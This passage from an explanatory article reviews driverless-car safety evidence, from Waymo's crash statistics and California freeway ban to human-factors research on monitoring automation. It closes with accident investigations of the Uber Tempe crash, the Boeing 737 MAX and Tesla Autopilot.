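The companies write the crash descriptions, and the wording can influence readers. Jang had a language model classify the crashes from these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study which vehicle struck the other. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times that a vehicle struck them from behind. For human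 drivers, the two numbers are equal. Hard braking by driverless cars could cause some of the collisions from behind, although Jang found no sign of this in the data.

Another objection is that the average human crash rate is a low standard because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating this average does not make a driverless car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. The crash record is therefore not a direct test of whether Waymo's cars match the "competent and careful" driver in the UN rules.

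The record also combines many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues that constant changes to Waymo's software and cars make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo says splitting the record by version would leave too few miles in each part. However, recent versions account for most of the driving because the fleet has grown so quickly. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, so the record provides almost no evidence about winter driving.

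### How many deaths would human drivers have caused?

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. The US death rate has been about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause three or four deaths in 271.3 million miles.

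That rate includes freeways, which have fewer fatal crashes per mile than surface streets. The IIHS data allow a closer match. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in about 222 billion miles. Over Waymo's distance, this gives

4,895 ÷ 222 billion × 271.3 million ≈ 6 involvements in fatal crashes.

This figure is higher partly because it counts vehicles instead of deaths, so a fatal collision between two cars counts twice. The same rule would count a fatal crash against Waymo even if a speeding car hit a Waymo that was waiting at a red light.

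Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars up to the end of 2024, but human drivers would have been expected to have only about one over Waymo's 50 million miles. For the longer record, Waymo's total of about three crashes with serious injury or death limits how many can have been fatal, apart from any whose police reports it couldn't obtain. The method used earlier for failure-free tests then gives these upper bounds:

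| Fatal crashes involving a Waymo | Upper bound on its rate per 100 million miles (95% confidence) | Below the human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

Even if Waymo had had no fatal crashes, the record would show only that its fatal crash rate was at most half the human rate, a much weaker result than 95% fewer serious injuries. The human rate is also uncertain. Awan reports that drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes on surface streets 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, so a different mix of cities could easily change the number of fatal crashes expected of human drivers from six to four or eight.

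The fall in serious injuries is still good evidence that deaths will fall too, as long as Waymo's worst crashes are not unusually deadly. Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructing human drivers' crashes can't reveal new kinds of crashes that only a driverless car would cause.

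### Recalls over school buses, floods and roadworks

Despite its low average crash rate, Waymo has had to recall its software several times because of failures in particular situations. It issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Koopman uses a similar example to argue that a good average shouldn't excuse dangerous behavior. A recall in 2026 concerned flooded roads, and Claims Journal (2026) reported that Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle floods.

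The longest-running problem has been on freeways. Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). After corrective work, the cars gradually returned to freeways from late July (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

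On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car to make it slow down. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions.

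California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from running them on freeways on November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026) that driverless operation there posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, and had continued to do so despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents.

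The order became public on November 17. It applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has not set a date for a decision, and there were no reports by early December that freeway rides had resumed.

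### Why a good average did not prevent the ban

Waymo's safety figures cover only surface streets, so the DMV's order doesn't contradict them. Even a comparison that included freeways might have missed the problem, because a car that enters a closed lane without hitting anything doesn't add to the crash count, however close it comes to a worker. Suppose each incursion has a 1% chance of killing someone. The chance of at least one death in 15 incursions is then about 14%, but if none causes a crash, the crash record is the same as if the cars had never left the open lanes.

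Roadworks are also foreseeable. After the June recall, they were a known unsafe scenario, area 2 in the ISO 21448 table. Failing again in a known scenario reflects worse on a company's safety process than failing in a new one. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which also suggests a common cause, since the cars share software.

Despite the incidents, the fix may have improved the cars a great deal and still fallen short. To judge its effect, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly between July and November, and how often human drivers enter closed lanes. The DMV applied something closer to the standard of no unreasonable risk in any situation than to a comparison of averages.

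Under the ban, Waymo's cars still carry passengers on surface streets with nobody at the wheel, while freeway testing continues with trained specialists in the driver's seat. In effect, the regulator narrowed the operational design domain for unsupervised operation, and continuous monitoring returned only on the roads where the failures had occurred.

### Tesla and other companies

Waymo's record is not evidence about driverless cars in general. Cruise, a former competitor owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but didn't calculate a crash rate because they had no comparable mileage figures. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies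 must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

Tesla's crash record has the same gap. The company opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began giving some rides without one in January 2026. The next month, Fortune reported that Tesla's robotaxis were crashing four to eight times as often as human drivers. An employee was on board for most of that driving, so the estimate doesn't measure how the cars perform unsupervised.

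Such estimates also depend on which crashes they count. Suppose a company reports 20 crashes in a million miles. That is nearly five times the human rate in the IIHS study, which was 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. But if only four of the 20 are serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, the company's cars crash at about the same rate as human drivers.

Comparing Tesla's reports directly with Waymo's is no easier, for several reasons:

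- Federal reporting rules changed on June 16, 2025, days before Tesla's service opened. Companies no longer have to report every crash without injuries that causes less than $1,000 of damage. Much of Waymo's record dates from before the change, so the two companies' total crash counts don't measure the same thing.
- Companies describe driverless operation differently. Waymo entered "none" as the type of driver, while Cruise entered a remote operator. When Jang searched reports from 2021 to 2024 for "none", 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's.
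- Towing is a poor guide to severity. Companies may tow a car with little damage because it can't resume driving itself. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow, and 159 in which the other vehicle did.
- The companies operate in different places. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the same crash rate could be mediocre in one city and excellent in the other.

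Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report mileage by month, location and type of supervision. With those figures, Tesla could show fairly quickly whether its unsupervised cars injure people less often than human drivers do. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, so about 920,000 unsupervised miles without an injury crash would be enough to conclude with 95% confidence that Tesla's rate is lower. For serious-injury crashes, the benchmark is 0.17 per million miles, so it would take about 18 million miles without one.

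## Experiments on people who monitor automation

Waymo still tests its cars on California freeways, with trained specialists in the driver's seat. The specialists make those tests safer only if they catch the cars' mistakes, and the share they catch is *c* in the earlier formula, *e*(1 − *c*) + *h*. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people detect rare faults, and they have found several reasons why people miss them.

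### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The best-known explanation comes from a five-page paper, mostly about industrial plants. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation can make an operator's job harder instead of removing it. Her argument has these steps:

1. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that they can't work out how to automate.
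2. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. After years of only monitoring, the expert may perform like a beginner.
4. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to act suddenly has no time for this.
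5. Something has usually gone wrong by the time of a takeover, so the operator needs more skill than usual.
6. People can't watch effectively for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails.
7. If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more into account, the person can't check each decision as it happens. The monitor can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

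Making operators keep a written log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Monitoring is also dull. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

Many of the people who monitored plants in 1983 had previously run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automation was relying on their skills, which later generations of operators would not have. She concluded that the most successful automation may require the most operator training, because operators get so little practice.

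Bainbridge supported the argument with other people's research and examples from industry rather than an experiment of her own. Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, describes an earlier experiment that fits the argument well. Wickens and Kessel found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation controlling it.

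### Attention over a two-hour watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from Norman Mackworth's research for the Royal Air Force. People watched a clock-like device, whose pointer normally moved in single steps, and looked for occasional double steps. According to Noyes's history of this research, they detected fewer double steps as time went on and took longer to detect them. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Psychologists call this fall in the detection of rare signals the vigilance decrement.

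A 10% fall is milder than Bainbridge's phrase "humanly impossible" suggests, but it can matter a great deal for safety. If a person monitoring automation catches 90 of every 100 errors at the start of a watch and 81 after half an hour, the number of missed errors almost doubles, from 10 to 19.

### Complacency

Even a fresh and alert person may stop checking a system that has usually been right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the first experimental evidence of this automation complacency in 1993. In their experiment, people monitored automation for failures while doing other tasks. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting failures than the others.

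Tiredness alone can't explain this difference, because the difference depended on how the automation behaved. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

These results suggest that complacency is partly a sensible way to divide attention. Someone with several tasks gains little by checking the one that a machine nearly always does correctly, until the machine makes a mistake. A rest break might reduce the vigilance decrement, but it wouldn't make checking the machine more worthwhile.

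### Better routine performance, worse recovery

In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens calls a broader version of this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. When a machine does more of a task, it helps more while it works, but people cope worse when it fails.

Wickens and three colleagues tested this idea by combining 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. For example, software might only summarize a patient's symptoms, or it might choose the treatment as well. The researchers calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and several results:

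| Result | Correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance when people have to take the task back | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload that people report | −0.24 |

The trade-off was much stronger in experiments where automation went from analyzing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for recovery from failure. Only six experiments made that comparison, and not all of them tested recovery.

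Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Only three experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and those showed no clear difference.

More capable automation can still be safer overall despite the lumberjack effect. Suppose a new system reduces a car's dangerous errors from one in 1,000 hours to one in 10,000, but its drivers pay less attention and catch half the errors instead of 90%. The rate of uncaught errors still falls, from one in 10,000 hours to one in 20,000. The improvement would disappear only if the drivers caught no errors.

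### How long a takeover takes

A driver who notices a problem still needs time to act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Takeover time, measured from the warning or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button, averaged 2.72 seconds.

At 30 meters per second (67 mph), a car travels 82 meters in that time. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s², the car needs another 56 meters to stop, for a total of 138 meters.

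Averages in different experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some drivers had much more time available than others. Zhang and colleagues cite these figures from an earlier review of 25 studies (the distances are for a car at 30 m/s):

| Time available | Average takeover time | Distance traveled before takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 34 meters |
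| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 62 meters |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 81 meters |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 91 meters |

The longest average takeover time came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare may check their mirrors and adjust their seats before taking over, so a long takeover time can be a sign of care. Drivers who take over quickly may be swerving hard without having had time to look.

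Holding a phone or another device also added an average of 1.33 seconds to the takeover time, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 40 meters. Drivers who had already taken over once were a second faster the next time. In a smaller group of studies, drivers took over about 1.4 seconds faster with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual warning.

Zhang and colleagues caution against using their average response times to decide how much warning is safe, because the slowest drivers are the ones most likely to crash. If 999 drivers respond in 2.7 seconds and one sleeps for a minute before responding, the average is still below 2.8 seconds. Some averages also leave out drivers who never responded.

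Drivers can take hold of the wheel before they understand what the traffic around them is doing. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, ran experiments on a test track and public roads. For up to 15 seconds after a takeover request, drivers looked at the road ahead less than in ordinary driving, partly because they were looking at the instruments. At 30 m/s, a car travels 450 meters in that time.

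Drivers who are supposed to be watching can also react late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant maneuver later and had less time left before a collision when they were monitoring the automation than when they were driving manually. Most responded to hazards proactively when driving manually.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

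In the experiments described so far, a driver might fail because of poor attention or too little time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) found that drivers could also fail while looking straight at an obstacle, because they waited for the car to avoid it.

Victor and several colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, ran three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. The main result comes from 76 of them, and *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes their drives. A Volvo followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). It seemed to steer and brake by itself, but a safety driver in the back seat, out of the driver's view, was controlling it. The car ahead then changed lanes suddenly to reveal a stationary garbage bag or inflatable car about 60 meters, or three seconds,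 away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

The drivers knew that this might happen. Sixteen had received written instructions and the other 60 classroom training. The instructions stressed that drivers had to supervise the car, and gave objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene. The drivers also received reminders if they looked away too often or for too long.

The reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Some never put their hands on the wheel. Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterward that they had expected the car to act. Thirty drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but they didn't respond any sooner than the rest.

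In this experiment, the formula's *c* was 0.72. If a car made such an error once every 1,000 hours, monitoring this reliable would reduce crashes to one in about 3,600 hours. An aircraft safety analysis may assume a much higher *c*, 1, for a crew that receives a recognizable warning. The experiment had only 76 drivers, so the true share who would crash could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

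Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the test, so the crash may have influenced their answers. Poor attention may also have contributed, because 70% of those who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road during the previous half hour. Drivers could also look at the object and still crash if they didn't realize they needed to act.

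### Endsley's ironies of AI

Drivers need to predict what their cars will do, and machine learning may make that harder. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended Bainbridge's argument with five ironies:

- AI is still not very intelligent.
- The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the harder it is for people to understand.
- The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its weaknesses.
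- The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to judge its limits and biases and decide when to use it.
- The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it.

The first irony described the AI of 2023 and is now outdated. The other four don't depend on AI being weak, and may become more important as AI improves.

Endsley begins with mental models, the ideas people use to predict what a machine will do. Programmers can inspect hand-written rules, but a trained network has no readable list of rules, so users have to learn its limits from experience. An update can make that experience out of date without their knowing. A driver may have learned that the car handles a particular junction badly, but the next version may handle it better or worse.

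People can usually compensate for an unreliable tool by paying more attention when it is likely to fail, but they have to notice when their understanding is poor. Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their awareness had very little relation to measurements of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, improved their awareness, while 45% reported being more complacent.

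The judgments of people and AI also aren't independent. A person who sees an AI system's recommendation first may treat it as a starting point and look for evidence that supports it. The person and the system may then make the same mistakes, as separately written programs can. This also matters for clinicians who read scans with AI.

Endsley predicts that people will monitor AI less effectively as it improves, but bases this on earlier research, not an experiment on modern AI. The prediction is plausible, though the lumberjack example shows why the person and the AI together could still become safer.

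### Which remedies help

Giving drivers more time has some of the best experimental support. Zhang and colleagues found that longer warnings lead to slower takeovers, and they cite an earlier review of 11 studies as evidence that the takeovers are also better. Liang (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with both findings, but they measured only speed.

Pipkorn found a much larger effect on the test track. None of the drivers crashed when their automated car issued a takeover request before they met the same kind of obstacle as in the Victor experiment. They didn't have to watch the road until the request, so a timely warning worked better than half an hour of supervision. This is evidence against the rule's assumption that nobody can intervene in time without watching. But a car can give a warning only if it detects that it is approaching its limits, and the automation in the Victor experiment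 was supposed to be unable to detect the obstacle.

**Driver-attention cameras** are meant to catch people looking away, but they cannot detect whether a driver expects the car to stop. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation, and others did not. The Victor experiment tested something close to a camera system, with a researcher watching the drivers on video and triggering the reminders. The drivers kept their eyes on the road, but more than a quarter still crashed.

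**Better information about the automation** has usually helped in experiments. Wickens reviewed 15 studies of "transparency", such as displays that show the automation's confidence or the data behind its advice. In 12 of them, transparency reduced the harm to performance when automation failed, and in the other three it didn't increase the harm. Explaining limits beforehand also counts as transparency, although classroom training on limits didn't prevent the crashes in the Victor experiment. Wickens notes that people learn more reliably from experience than from descriptions.

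**Planted faults** could provide that experience. People's detection declines less during a long listening task if signals become more frequent. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse, because people made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Wickens suggests exposing people to a failure during training instead, so that they don't encounter their first one in real use. The one-second improvement on a second takeover suggests that practice helps, but drivers in those experiments had reason to expect another request. None of the 18 experiments in the lumberjack analysis exposed people to a failure during training.

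According to Noyes, shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved detection in Mackworth's experiments, as did amphetamines in the short term. A control room can rotate its staff every half hour, but someone driving alone has nobody to take over.

**Adaptive automation** shifts tasks between the person and the machine according to the situation or the person's state. In one version, the person drives, and the car takes control only when a camera detects that they are distracted. This keeps the driver in practice and involved with the traffic. But the more often a system switches control, the more often people face the takeover delays described above. A simpler option is to let automation provide information while people choose the actions. Wickens expects this to reduce the harm from failures, but it gives up some of the benefit when the automation works.

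### What simulators and short drives leave out

Nearly all the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used simulators, and only five used real cars. A simulated crash can't injure anyone, so drivers may take more risks or respond less urgently. A simulator may also lack the motion and visual cues that help drivers judge whether something ahead is moving.

Using simulators may have made some results look worse than they would be on a road. In experiments with real cars, Pipkorn could not confirm the severe delays that simulator studies had found after automated driving. This may be partly because her cars gave warnings before the hazard appeared, whereas many simulator studies assumed less capable automation.

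Short sessions could bias the results in the other direction. *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving* used ten-minute simulator drives with students and research staff, and acknowledges that changes in attention might take longer to appear in a real car. Drivers in the Victor experiment met an obstacle after 30 minutes. If a real car makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives it for an hour a day will go almost three years, on average, before encountering one. A half-hour test can't measure how much trust builds up or how much skill fades over that time.

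Researchers can also observe each person's response to a first automation failure only once. If 28% of drivers crash, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 300 drivers, roughly four times as many as in the Victor experiment. Measuring how often an attentive driver misses an obvious hazard would take far more.

### Where monitoring works

Monitoring works better when the process is slow. Bainbridge thought an operator could safely shut down a plant by hand if it could run for several minutes while the operator worked out what was wrong. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If designers couldn't provide one and the possible harm was unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. A car that reveals an obstacle three seconds ahead is much closer to the fast failures than to the slow ones.

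Making failures obvious also helps. Automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for it for as long as possible, so Bainbridge wanted automation to report unusual corrections as well as breakdowns. Too many alarms can confuse an operator, but a clear sound can draw attention to a fault that nobody would have found by watching.

Predictable failures are easier to handle than unpredictable ones. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognize situations in which the automation would predictably fail. Before those failures, the drivers changed where they looked. They also put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when the automation failed unpredictably, for example because of a mechanical fault. All 16 received the training, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

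Practice matters most when a crew has little time. Bainbridge thought well-rehearsed actions could "buy time" in an emergency if people practiced them often in a realistic simulator. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift. Unknown faults can't be rehearsed, so she wanted training to cover general ways of solving problems as well as fixed procedures. Plants and airlines can schedule such practice, but most car owners never rehearse a takeover.

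## Accidents and usage data from supervised automation

Accident investigations show how people responded to real failures, rather than ones a researcher arranged for an experiment. The people involved had often used the automation for months. Investigators can recover sensor logs, video and phone records, and can sometimes reconstruct a crash to within a fraction of a second.

They are much worse at showing how often such failures happen, because they cover only the failures that led to accidents. In the formula used earlier, only the errors that the monitor misses, *e*(1 − *c*), can end in an accident. Suppose a fleet of supervised cars has 100 crashes in a year. The crash reports could look the same whether the cars made 200 dangerous errors and the drivers caught half of them, or the cars made 10,000 and the drivers caught 99%.

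### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an automated test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with its own driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

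| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects the object to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
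| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the SUV's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes it back to "bicycle", now in the SUV's path, and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The software detected the woman in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated a person walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. This condition was foreseeable, since Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians and the operators met them routinely, but Uber left it to the human monitor to handle.

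Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

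Based on the recorded speeds, the SUV was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the software recognized the emergency. Stopping in that distance would have required immediate braking at 8.4 m/s². The dry road allowed about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited the software to 7. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the reduction would have been smaller.

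The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. On this trip she looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

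About 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging, but she missed the later hazard, which she had to notice on her own.

Several of Uber's decisions had left her as the main defense:

- Uber's system switched off Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the two companies' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.
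- About five months before the crash, Uber went from two people in each car to one. A new tablet had made it easier to log events, and using one operator let the company run more cars.
- Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom reviewed the video. From April 2017 to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the others. It kept records only of checks that found a violation, so nobody can calculate what share of operators used their phones.

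The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. The agency described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Watching television at the wheel is also misconduct, but the 18 other cases suggest that replacing her would not have solved the problem. When Uber resumed testing that December, it had restored the second operator and Volvo's braking, added a camera that detected inattention immediately, and cut its top test speed from 45 mph to 25.

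### Google's decision to give up on watching drivers

Google had seen similar behavior about five years earlier. It lent employees cars that could drive themselves on freeways, told them to watch the road at all times and filmed them. In one recording, with the car traveling at 65 mph, an employee turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, said in 2017 that others had napped or put on makeup.

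Google dropped the idea of selling a car that a driver had to monitor and set out to build one that needed no driver. Its recordings of drivers are weak evidence of how common lapses in attention were, because Google never published how many trips it reviewed. But the drivers knew that the car was experimental and that a camera was recording them, which should have made them more careful than ordinary customers.

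### The Boeing 737 MAX

The operator in Tempe knew what to watch for but looked away. The pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners were paying attention, but Boeing had left the function they had to counter, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), out of their manuals. MCAS automatically pushed the airplane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

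Boeing had expected crews to treat such a malfunction like any other runaway movement of the horizontal tail, for which pilots already had a procedure. In its safety analysis, the company assumed they would react in about four seconds, treating the crew's response as certain, a practice described earlier.

The NTSB examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The bad sensor reading also set off other warnings, including a vibrating control column and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB was concerned that the accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear direction. It recommended testing how pilots respond to all the possible alerts together, which, according to Aerospace America, Boeing had not done before the MAX first entered service.

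Monitoring can fail even when a person notices the fault and knows the remedy, if they can't complete it. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the Ethiopian pilots switched off the electric trim, but the airplane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, so they switched the trim back on.

The Lion Air airplane had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew used the procedure and landed safely. Crews therefore stopped the malfunction on one of the three flights known to have had it. That gives a *c* of one third, but with only three cases the true value could plausibly be from 1% to 91%. Indonesia's investigators found that the earlier crew's maintenance entry left out the vibrating control column and the procedure they had used, so the next crew had no written record of either.

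### What NHTSA found in Tesla's Autopilot crashes

Cars provide many more cases. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. NHTSA began investigating after Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked at crash scenes. Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes with video, drivers should have been able to see these vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact. Many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action to avoid the crash.

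By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially said to have been in use. It set aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were inadequate. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) divides the other 467 into three groups:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
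| The car lost grip, for instance on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver's steering switched off the automatic steering by accident | 111 |

The frontal collisions were the deadliest, with 14 deaths. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 cases with sufficient data, and for at least ten seconds in 19. At 30 m/s (67 mph), a car covers 150 meters in five seconds, and an average driver in the takeover experiments would have needed about 138 meters to respond and stop. Yet in 82% of the 135 crashes where NHTSA could identify the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

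That figure covers only crashes, and a driver who brakes five seconds early usually avoids one and isn't counted. The figure is good evidence that Tesla's attention checks failed to keep these drivers engaged, since they had met the system's requirements, but it doesn't measure how many other drivers were just as inattentive and avoided a crash by luck.

The group of 111 crashes involved a different weakness. A driver who pushed hard enough on the wheel switched off the steering but not the cruise control, and might not notice that the car was no longer steering itself. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. These crashes belong partly to *h* in the formula, the harm people cause by intervening. NHTSA found that rival systems paused their steering help when the driver steered and then resumed it. It called Tesla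 an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that did so much by itself, under a name that suggests the driver isn't in control.

Sometimes a driver overrides the automation completely. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a car that hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman after the driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. A count of crashes "involving Autopilot" would be misleading if this one were classed as an automation error that the driver failed to catch.

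NHTSA could not calculate a reliable crash rate either. Tesla's cars generally report a crash automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. Even a severe crash may go unreported if it breaks the car's antenna or happens where there is no phone signal.

### The recall and the doubts about it

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to update their software. The update enlarged some warnings, checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they switched Autopilot on, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. By the end of 2025, Tesla had installed the update in 98.8% of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

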